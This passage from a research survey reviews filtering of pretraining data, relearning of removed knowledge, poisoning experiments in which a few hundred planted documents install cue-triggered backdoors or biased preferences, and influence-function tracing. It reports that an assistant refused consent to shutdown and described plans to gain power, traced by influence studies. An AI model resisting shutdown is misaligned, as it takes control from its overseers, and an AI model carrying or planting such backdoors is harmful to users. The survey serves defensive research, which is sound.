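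This precision depends on good labels. The researchers' best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they flipped some of its labels at random, filtering became less effective, and the first few added errors did the most damage. A classifier's own errors may do more harm than random ones, since it can miss an entire type of text.

They found that a developer with a weak classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold and deleting far more text, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with their word list. A large enough model can still learn most other subjects from what remains, although its general performance suffers. Token classifiers also coped better with poor training labels. A large token classifier trained on a small one's labels became more accurate than the small one, while a large document classifier trained the same way became less accurate.

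### Putting unwanted knowledge where it can be deleted

Another approach is to keep the harmful text and control where the model stores what it learns from it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the thousands of units that process information between attention steps. The training then worked as follows:

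- Text that the classifier labelled as unwanted changed only the reserved parameters.
- Text that it confidently labelled as safe ran with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learned to manage without them.
- All other text could change any parameter.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

Missed documents fall into the third group. The researchers found that these documents still mostly changed the reserved parameters, apparently because the model had already started to store the subject there. Filtering offers no comparable protection, because a model learns from a missed document as it would from any other.

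To measure the benefit, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, this leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, but it was higher in smaller models.

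Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, so a second test is more informative. The team trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's imperfect topic labels. At the same level of general performance, their method removed more biology than a filter that deleted only biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their method needed about 5% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text.

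Localisation may also help with behavioural tendencies. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied a related technique to models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. In the reinforcement learning, the monitors that flagged bad behaviour had systematic blind spots, which are more realistic than random label errors.

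### How quickly filtered models relearn

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of an educational web corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that used part of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting medical documents.

They argue that classifier errors cause two problems in this method. A missed medical document stays in the ordinary data and teaches the model medicine, and suppression can offset this only if its effect spreads beyond the documents used for it. A harmless document that the classifier flags may be lost from training and also used to make the model worse. They did not vary the classifier's quality, so the size of either effect is unknown.

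Their results for filtering alone are much less encouraging than those of O'Brien and colleagues. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 0.10 million tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model, roughly 0.0005% of the size of its pretraining text. With suppression, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many but still very few.

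| Experiment | Subject removed | Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Measure of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats | Resistance for up to 300 million tokens | Answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 85 million tokens (92 million with the stricter filter) | Prediction of Wikipedia articles |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | Prediction of PubMed papers |

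Much of this gap probably comes from the way each team measured relearning. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages and had no extra training on PubMed, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how medical papers are written, without learning much medicine. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had already trained on Wikipedia biology articles. Their filtered models therefore had less to gain from learning the style, and they needed most of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the corpus to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the fastest learning rate for each attack.

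DETER therefore weakens the claim that filtering makes a subject hard to relearn in absolute terms, but does not overturn the finding that filtering outlasts post-training safeguards. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 13 million tokens to recover it. Glarou and Jaggi tested the same unlearning method only on a model already trained on filtered data, so their results don't allow a comparison between filtering and unlearning alone.

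Training on even 300 million tokens is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100 in computing time. In their own experiments on models that predict protein sequences instead of ordinary text, restoring what filtering had removed from the largest model cost about $80.

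O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect the real obstacle to be the data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. Nobody has measured how good that text must be, so it is uncertain how much protection the difficulty of collecting it gives.

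It is also unclear whether filtering will last longer or shorter in larger models. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without teaching them how to respond to check. When they restored that training, the models reached the target skill with less than 1% of the data they would have needed from scratch, not counting a short warm-up. Learning an arbitrary rule of similar difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real one, so the models had evidently learned much of the missing skill from the rest of chess. The better a model was at chess overall, the less data it needed. A 7-billion-parameter model relearned a programming language in a similar way.

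Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models, where larger models needed more computing power and a larger share of their original training data to recover. There is no general guarantee in either direction. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example of a model that contains no information about the excluded data but still recovers in a single training step.

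As with toxic language, the case for acting during pretraining is strongest for a model that anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private should worry more about hazardous information that users paste into the prompt or the chatbot finds online. Filtering doesn't help with that, so it also needs post-training or a separate system that checks requests and answers.

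## Rare documents: how few examples are enough

O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter probably left about 80,000 documents on biological threats in the training data, and their models still learned little about the subject. Yet a model can learn some behaviours from only 250 documents. The documents a filter misses could therefore be harmless or more than enough to produce harmful behaviour, depending on what they teach and how much other text covers the same subject.

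### Why models memorise rare examples

Image classifiers typically reproduce the given labels for 95% to 100% of their training examples, including mislabelled ones, even when they label only 50% to 80% of new images correctly. Textbook theory suggests that a good learner would find the general pattern in its data and ignore the oddities. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that classifiers may have to fit these oddities to be accurate.

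Feldman counts an example as memorised if the model gets it right mainly because it was in the training data. For example i, with input x and correct label y, in a dataset S:

mem(i) = P(y given x, after training on S) − P(y given x, after training on S without i)

A score near 1 means the model needed this particular example to give its answer, and a score near 0 means it would have given the same answer anyway, usually because other examples teach the same thing.

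The argument for memorising starts from the fact that data fall into many small groups. Photographs of birds, for instance, differ by species, angle and background, and a few combinations are common while many others are rare. If a group appears once among n training examples, it may make up about one in n of all images, in which case it will probably appear again and the model will benefit from having learned it. It may also be an outlier that never recurs. One example is not enough to tell which, so a model has to memorise both kinds to achieve the best possible accuracy.

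Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A learner that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%.

For filtering, the theory implies that one harmful document could affect the model by itself if it is the only one of its kind, while deleting one of 10,000 similar documents should change almost nothing.

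Testing the theory directly would mean retraining several times without each example in turn, which for 50,000 images comes to millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used a method that needed far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and gave each model a random 70% of the training set. Each photograph was therefore in the training data of about 1,400 models and absent for about 600. By comparing these two groups for each photograph, they could calculate memorisation scores for all the photographs from the same 2,000 models.

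About 32% of the photographs scored 0.3 or more for memorisation. Removing them lowered accuracy on new photographs by 3.4%, while removing a random 32% lowered it by 2.6%. The memorised photographs were therefore slightly more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled or had little to do with their label. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, a simpler collection with many similar examples of each handwritten digit.

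A search for single training photographs that made a large difference to a single test photograph found 1,641 such pairs. These pairs involved 1,462 test photographs, of which 1,298 depended strongly on only one training photograph. So one example can be decisive, but this was true for less than 3% of the test set.

A model may also combine things it has seen only once. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved this for a linear model, where the error on a new combination grows only in proportion to its number of rare features. They also trained small networks to add up the numbers shown in three pictures, and included some handwritten characters that appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each picture separately could handle new sums with two of these characters, provided they had memorised their training data.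 Networks that took in all three pictures together did much worse. If language models can do the same, two documents that look harmless separately could contribute to one harmful answer, and a filter that scores documents one at a time would miss both.

### 250 planted documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents it takes to teach a language model one specific behaviour. They planted documents that taught the model to write gibberish whenever a rare cue appeared in its prompt. Security researchers call this a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the cue.

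The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data. The larger models also had far more ordinary text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained 72 models in total, three for each combination of model size, amount of ordinary text and number of planted documents.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data, or 0.00016%. They made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's data, a share more than 20 times as large, but the effect was about the same. Success therefore depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, probably because larger models learn more from each example, which makes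 up for the extra ordinary text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a cue was present. The number of planted examples needed to teach this behaviour changed little when the amount of other data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Complying with harmful requests is closer to what a harmful chatbot does than producing gibberish is, but the model still refused such requests when the cue was absent.

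In another of their experiments, the cue made a model switch from English to German, and further training on ordinary text slowly weakened this planted behaviour. How quickly it faded depended on how the planted text had been distributed, but with only three variants, the researchers drew no conclusion about why. They also did not test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives the post-training that commercial chatbots go through.

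### Which planted behaviours survive post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested this with a much larger share of planted text. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% taught one of four behaviours. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO with ordinary data meant to make the models helpful and safe.

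| Planted behaviour | Cue needed? | After supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or stating a chosen falsehood | No | Survived |

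They tested smaller shares only for gibberish, which still survived at 0.001%. That is about a million tokens, the same order of magnitude as Souly and colleagues' 420,000.

Complying with harmful requests, the planted behaviour most like that of a harmful chatbot, did not survive post-training. One possible reason is that the post-training data included many harmful requests with safe answers, which trained directly against compliance, but nothing about gibberish. The models may also have been too weak to learn the behaviour in the first place. When the cue followed a harmful request, they often produced broken text instead of a refusal or a useful answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a more capable model with enough planted data might learn it, so their result is only weak evidence that ordinary safety training would remove it.

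The planted preferences matter more for this question than the gibberish, because they appeared without a cue. The documents taught a model, for example, that one brand of printer is better than another, or that California is larger than Texas. Ordinary web text rarely compares two particular printers, so there was little other text to counteract the planted documents. The false facts are a harder test, since ordinary text contradicts at least some of them, but the models shifted towards those too. A small share of text can evidently bias a model's answers for every user who asks about a narrow topic. But the share used here, 0.1%, is about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's data.

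Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a behaviour planted in pretraining could survive supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and that it persisted more strongly in larger models.

### When the number matters and when the share does

Surprisingly, 260 billion tokens of ordinary text do little to dilute the effect of 250 documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) offers a mathematical model that helps explain this, although it studies a slightly different effect: how much worse a model gets at its ordinary task when a share ε of its training data is corrupt.

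In this model, the learner estimates many separate features, each from the training examples that involve it. If a feature has only a few clean examples, they can't outweigh a single corrupt one. Reducing ε, the share of examples that are corrupt, then makes any given feature less likely to have a corrupt example, but doesn't reduce the damage to the features that have one. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, the corrupt ones are averaged in with them, and the damage depends only on the corrupt share.

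The two situations lead to different formulas for the damage, assuming that the learner limits the influence of extreme values as well as it can:

- few clean examples per feature: damage ∝ ε^(q/(q+2))
- many clean examples per feature: damage ∝ ε^(2−2/q)

Here q describes how quickly extreme values become rarer in the data. With q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. A filter that removed 99% of the corrupt data would then reduce the damage by 90% where clean examples are scarce and by 99% where they are plentiful. For q below about 1.24, the filter would reduce the damage more where clean examples are scarce.

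Simulations of this simplified model match the formulas. It is less certain that the formulas apply to language models, because Halder and colleagues rely on several unproven assumptions to make the connection and measure general quality rather than a planted behaviour. Still, the distinction fits the experiments well. A rare cue is an extreme case of scarcity, because even a large amount of ordinary text contains no examples of how to respond to it.

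Text without a special cue seems much easier to dilute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run of a version of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 210 billion tokens. In one, they inserted questions from standard tests, along with the answers. Four repetitions of each question raised the model's accuracy on them by only about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points. The model forgot much of what it had learned from the questions as training continued. In the same run, it learned two of Zhang and colleagues' cued behaviours, producing gibberish and repeating the prompt, from planted text. The comparison is loose, because the planted text made up 235 million tokens, far more than a few questions.

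Adding ordinary text can even strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, another open model, on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Every request contained the same cue, and the answers were obsolete names from an 1838 book. When the cue appeared in unrelated questions, the model answered in a nineteenth-century manner 8.1% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 requests without the cue, answered with current bird names, and the rate rose to 71.9%, while staying low for questions without the cue.

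Their explanation is that birds and the cue always appeared together in the first model's training data, so the model could not learn which of the two went with old-fashioned answers. The added examples showed that birds alone do not call for old names, which left the cue as the signal for using them.

They saw the same effect with a harmful trait. They fine-tuned the model on 970 examples of cheating on small tasks, each with an instruction that openly asked for cheating. When given that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before the training. When they replaced about four fifths of the examples with honest answers under a normal instruction, the rate under the cheating instruction rose to 15.7%, but the rate under the normal instruction did not rise. A developer who filtered this dataset and missed a fifth of the cheating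 could therefore end up with a worse model than one who filtered nothing, at least for prompts that resemble the cheating examples.

The effect still depended on having enough old bird names. With only 100 of them instead of 600, and the same total number of examples, a second model gave old-fashioned answers 7.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% in the full experiment. In a related experiment that taught a model to answer in German, removing the shared cue from the planted examples eliminated the effect. Harmful text that a filter misses may have no such cue, so these results do not show that cleaning a web corpus makes what remains more dangerous. They do support Clarke and colleagues' warning against judging suspect examples in isolation, because the effect of an example depends on the data around it.

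### Passages that survive their own removal

The planting experiments add text and look for an effect. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed text instead. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then searched for 50-token passages that it could finish word for word when given the first half. They found 151,598, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

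With only exact copies removed, the new model could still complete about 40% of the passages. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, reduced this to about 1%, or roughly 1,500 passages. The proportions were similar for models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Near-duplicates in the original data explain most of the 40%. The researchers searched that data for a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one, with small differences that had kept the filter from matching them. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model reconstructing a passage without either similar text or an obvious pattern to follow. To confirm that similar text is enough, they fine-tuned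 other models on altered copies of recent articles, making sure that no copy shared a long run of tokens with its original. Some of these models then reproduced the original text word for word.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the main experiment in their OLMo-2-1B run, and their model completed 74.4% of the passages whose exact text it had never seen. This confirms the effect, but the gap between 74.4% and 40% means little, because the rate depends on which passages a team tests and how many similar copies remain.

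A developer who deletes a document and sees no change in the chatbot's behaviour may have left near-copies behind, which a broader search could find and remove. But a broader search also removes more harmless text, and it works only for something as specific as a passage, because a threat can be worded in thousands of ways that share no five words.

Removing text can also affect what a model reproduces from documents the developer left alone. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older language model, on the result. After every tenth of the training, they gave the model 25,000 prompts and checked its answers for the addresses. The model did not reproduce some addresses soon after training on them, but did after further training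 on other people's addresses.

To find out why, the researchers went back to the later batches, deleted text that overlapped with the names in these addresses, and repeated that part of the training. Across all their runs, 177 addresses had emerged late in this way. After the deletion, the model repeated only 10 of them. It had already seen all 177 in earlier batches, which the researchers did not change, so the deleted text had only made the model more likely to repeat them.

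That experiment had no random-removal control, but a smaller test gives some idea of the likely result. When the researchers replaced all the later training text with fresh text, four addresses emerged in about 36% of trials. Changing the text at random might therefore have prevented about two thirds of the cases, while the targeted deletion prevented 94%. The overlapping text seems to matter a good deal, but less than the figure of 177 addresses implies. Borkar and colleagues also found that removing some people's details and retraining could lead the model to reproduce other people's.

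### From planted documents to harmful dialogue

Dividing the half a million harmful documents left by the good filter in the worked example by 250 would not show that they could teach a model 2,000 bad behaviours, because natural harmful text differs a great deal from planted text. All 250 planted documents taught the same response to the same cue. The leftover documents would include scams, slurs, threats and pornography in many styles, and few of them would teach the same response to the same kind of prompt.

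Ordinary text also dilutes natural harmful text. Nothing else in the corpus shows how to respond to a planted cue, whereas millions of civil replies to questions about homework outnumber the insulting ones. If Halder and colleagues' distinction holds for language models, the share of insulting replies should matter more here than their number, and after filtering that share is tiny. The filtering experiments in earlier sections also suggest that leftover harmful text has little effect. Maini and colleagues' models complied with harmful requests at least as often after training on only the safest text as after training on everything, which is hard to explain by the few harmful documents that remained. And if O'Brien and colleagues' models learned so little from 80,000 leftover documents on biological threats, they would probably learn nothing measurable from 250 miscellaneous ones.

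However, the documents that a filter misses may be more alike than this suggests. Classifiers tend to fail on the same texts, so the missed documents probably share features, such as a coded vocabulary or the layout of a particular forum. A filter with 95% recall for a given type of harmful document misses 250 out of 5,000. HarmFormer, with 44% recall for hate and violence, would miss about as many out of 450. If 250 documents from one abusive community share a style that is rare elsewhere, the style could work as a cue. A chatbot might then become abusive with people who write in that style but pass every safety test written in standard English.

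Nobody has shown this in a commercial chatbot, but it suggests where to look. If a chatbot threatens people only in response to one narrow kind of prompt, a small group of documents is a plausible cause. The developer should then search the training data for near-copies and partial matches as well as exact ones. If the chatbot is rude in response to all kinds of prompts, a few hundred documents are an unlikely cause, and post-training is a better place to start.

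Deliberately planted text is harder to deal with at either stage. Developers can't easily cover a cue in post-training if they don't know about it. Zhang and colleagues expect documents that plant a preference, or teach a model to repeat its prompt, to pass most filters because they are written in plain English and contain nothing toxic.

These experiments added far less text than the experiments on natural toxic text. Li and colleagues added 4chan posts in steps of 5% of the training data, about 30,000 times the share that 250 documents made up in the data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. A direct test would add 250, 2,500 or 25,000 varied harmful documents without a common cue, vary the amount of ordinary text around them, and give every model the same post-training. If the models' behaviour depended on the number of harmful documents, raising a filter's recall from 95% to 99% could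 be worth losing more harmless text. If it depended on their share of the data, most of that extra filtering would probably be wasted.

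## Influence functions: estimating which examples caused a response

The idea of measuring an example's effect by retraining without it goes back to Cook and Weisberg in 1982, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field. Doing this for all n examples takes n + 1 training runs, or 939,344 for the Tulu 3 dataset. Influence functions estimate the same effects from a single trained model. They come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

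### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over N examples, where the loss L measures how badly the model predicts an example:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ)

Call the best parameters θ\*. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. The best parameters move to a new position θ(ε), where the slope of the total loss is again zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

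The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, shows how fast the best parameters move:

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ\*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The last step is to choose a quantity f to explain. For a chatbot, f is usually the log probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt. The chain rule gives the influence of z on f:

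I(z) = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

The rightmost term, ∇L, gives the direction in which training on z pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ weakens that push where the other data tightly constrain the parameters and strengthens it where they don't. ∇f then converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the answer's probability. I(z)/N estimates the effect of adding a second copy of z, and −I(z)/N estimates the effect of removing z.

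An influence estimate is simple enough to check by hand when the model only estimates an average. For the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² for each number x, the best θ is the mean, 2, and the Hessian is 1. At θ = 2, the slope of the loss for the number 10 is 2 − 10 = −8, so its influence on θ is 8. Removing it should change θ by 8 × (−1/5) = −1.6, so the predicted θ is 0.4, while the actual mean of the four remaining numbers is 0.

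The formula predicts the right direction for the change but only 80% of its size. As the 10 loses weight, θ falls faster and faster because the zeros make up more of the total weight, but the formula uses a constant rate. The error shrinks when each example is a smaller part of the data. With 999 zeros and one 10, the mean is 0.01, and the formula predicts a mean of 0.00001 after removing the 10, close to the true value of 0.

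A more serious problem is that H may have no inverse for neural networks, because they have no single best set of parameters and developers usually stop training before reaching any optimum. Researchers therefore replace H with an approximation, the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which has no negative eigenvalues, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal. The formula becomes −∇fᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L.

With this change, the formula approximates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit z slightly better or worse, while keeping its parameters and its other outputs close to where they were. It no longer estimates the effect of retraining without z, which can move both much further. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) argues that retraining is a poor standard for influence, because removing an example changes every later state of the model, and the result mixes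 the example's own effect with those later changes. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to describe what the model learned from z at one moment, but a developer deciding whether to filter z needs the total effect, including the later changes.

### EK-FAC: an inverse that language models can afford

A model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, got around this with an existing approximation called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It simplifies the table in three steps:

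1. It treats the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one smaller block per layer.
2. It splits each block into two much smaller tables. In a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient for each weight is the product of an input signal and an output signal. If these signals are unrelated, an M × M table for the inputs and a P × P table for the outputs are enough to reconstruct the block. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries and the two tables have 2 million between them. Inverting the two tables also inverts the block.
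3. It corrects the result. The two tables define a set of directions and an estimate of the curvature along each one. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature again from the model's actual gradients.

A team has to do this only once per model. For each answer it wants to explain, it then multiplies the answer's gradient by the approximate inverse and compares the result with the gradient of each training example. The standard method before EK-FAC could need thousands of steps for every new answer. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC was about as accurate and far faster. They also found that comparing the gradients directly, without the inverse, was less accurate, and that the passages ranked highest this way had no noticeable connection to the answer.

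Computing the gradient of every training passage in a whole corpus would still take as much computation as pretraining. A keyword search can reduce the work by keeping only the 10,000 passages that have the most distinctive words in common with the answer, but it misses passages that express a similar idea in different words. The team therefore also scanned text that had not been filtered by keyword, computing each passage's gradient once and comparing it with many answers at once. They scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens.

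### What Anthropic found in 2023

The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, studied four research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously analysed with influence functions had 300 million.

Influence was concentrated, but still spread over many passages. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. On the team's scale, a score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. No passage scored above 1 for any of the eight answers the team plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The team concluded that the model had learned these answers from many passages together.

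If the estimates are right, filtering out the source of a behaviour would be hard. Even a filter that deleted exactly the top 1% of passages would leave 48% to 88% of the positive influence. However, the team calls the measure crude and suspects that it understates how concentrated influence is.

For larger models, the most influential passages were related to the answer in more abstract ways. In one test, the prompt told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with this answer, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was about Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which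 a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The next described a man close to death in a desert, and another, from the keyword search, was a humorous account of chronic illness in which parts of the body argue with each other.

Toxicity filters aren't designed to remove any of these. To remove the apparent source of the refusal, a developer would have to decide, with little guidance from the list, how much fiction and memoir about survival to delete.

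The same change with model size appeared across languages. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that when the shutdown exchange was translated into Korean and Turkish, the ten top English passages influenced the translations considerably more in larger models. In two other tests, where the assistant described plans to make endless paperclips or to gain power, the most influential passages for the largest model were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

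Grosse and colleagues think the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text, and they regard the results as weak evidence against sophisticated planning. They found no near-copies of the answers, so any imitation was fairly abstract. But they note that if a model had learned to plan from a great many examples, no single passage would stand out, and influence functions would miss the planning.

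The team never removed the influential passages and retrained a model, so nobody knows whether the assistant would have accepted being shut down without Hal. They checked their estimates by adjusting finished models slightly, as the modified formula assumes, and only on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model. There are several other gaps between these scores and a commercial chatbot's behaviour:

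- The models had gone through pretraining only. The scores concern how a response became available to the model, and can't explain why a chatbot prefers it after post-training.
- The answers came from a different, larger assistant.
- The calculation covered only the layers that process each token separately, and left out the attention layers.
- The scan covered only part of the corpus.

One result may reflect a flaw in the method. For the test sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", a training passage with the office before the name had high influence. Reversing the order reduced the influence to what the name alone would have produced. The model may not learn from reversed sentences, or it may learn from them through larger changes during training that influence functions can't detect.

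### When every score is close to zero

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 conversations that teach a chatbot to insult people, and any 100 of them are enough to teach it. Removing one conversation changes nothing, so the correct score for each is zero. The scores add up to zero, which would imply that removing all 1,000 has no effect, but removing them all would eliminate the behaviour. Deleting the 500 highest-scoring conversations, or even 900, would change nothing, because at least 100 would remain.

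The formula gives low scores here because ∇L is small for any example the model already predicts well, and a model trained on 1,000 similar insults predicts each of them well. The bad-advice experiments by Paulo and colleagues show that this kind of redundancy occurs in language models.

Statisticians call this masking. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) warns that any method based on removing one observation at a time may fail when several are influential, and proposes measuring each observation's influence against many small random samples of the data instead. For the chatbot, this would work only if each sample were small enough for a single insult to make a difference, which means about a tenth of the data. Feldman and Zhang trained their image models on random 70% subsets, which would contain about 700 of the 1,000 insults.

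Less extreme cases produce scores that are too small but still useful. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) compared the summed influence of large, coherent groups of training examples with the actual effect of removing them. The sum followed the actual effect surprisingly well but tended to underestimate it. The averaging example shows the same underestimate. The mean of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 is 4. Removing one 10 lowers the mean by 1.5, but the formula predicts 1.2, which is 80% of the true change. Removing both lowers it by 4, but the two predictions add up to 2.4, which is only 60% of the true change.

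Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the way examples overlap. If f is a loss and u_S is the sum of H⁻¹∇L over all the examples in a group S, the estimated effect of removing the group is:

(1/N) ∇fᵀ u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

The first part is the ordinary sum of influences. The second uses H_f, the curvature of f, and in effect compares every pair of examples in the group. It is large when the examples affect f in similar ways. In six tests on small models, the new estimate matched the results of retraining substantially better than the plain sum did. When used to choose instruction data for Llama 3.1 8B, it also beat earlier influence-based and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks. Selection by standard influence scores produced worse data than random selection, partly because it kept picking similar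 examples.

The correction probably wouldn't help with the 1,000 insults. It uses the same gradients as the original formula, so if the model already predicts every insult well, the extra term is also close to zero.

### Tracing unsafe answers to unsafe examples

Redundancy makes it hard to show that an example caused a behaviour. It is easier to test whether attribution can find harmful examples that researchers have hidden in a dataset.

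Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, added 97 unsafe exchanges from the ToxicChat dataset, and 127 exchanges in which the assistant handled an unsafe request safely, to about 41,600 ordinary conversations. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the mixture, collected its unsafe answers, and ranked the training examples by how closely their gradients pointed in the same direction as the gradients of those answers. This method is related to influence functions but takes less computation because it leaves out the Hessian.

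Influence functions worked badly. Only 14 of the 100 examples they ranked highest were unsafe. The researchers attribute this to the harmless words that make up most of an unsafe answer. When they ranked the training data using the gradient of one word at a time, "poison", "commit" and "weapon" worked much better than "and", "the" and "on", which were almost useless. Adding up the gradients of all the words in a long answer obscures the contribution of the few useful ones.

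The repaired method, DABUF, starts from known unsafe training examples instead of the model's answers. A safety classifier suggests fewer than 200 candidates, which people check by hand. Using the confirmed examples as the target raised the number of unsafe examples in the top 100 from 14 to 51. In a second test with 65 unsafe exchanges from another dataset, XSTest-Response, the number rose from 19 to 57. However, the repair only helps a developer who already has some of the harmful data, so it can find more examples of a known problem but can't explain a strange answer whose source nobody suspects.

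The researchers then deleted the 100 examples each method ranked highest and retrained the model. On ToxicChat, unsafe requests had succeeded 28 times out of 30 before filtering, and still succeeded 26 times after filtering with DABUF. DABUF had left 46 of the 97 unsafe exchanges in the data, which may have been enough to sustain the behaviour. On XSTest-Response, DABUF missed only about eight unsafe exchanges, and successful requests fell from 10 out of 20 to 1.

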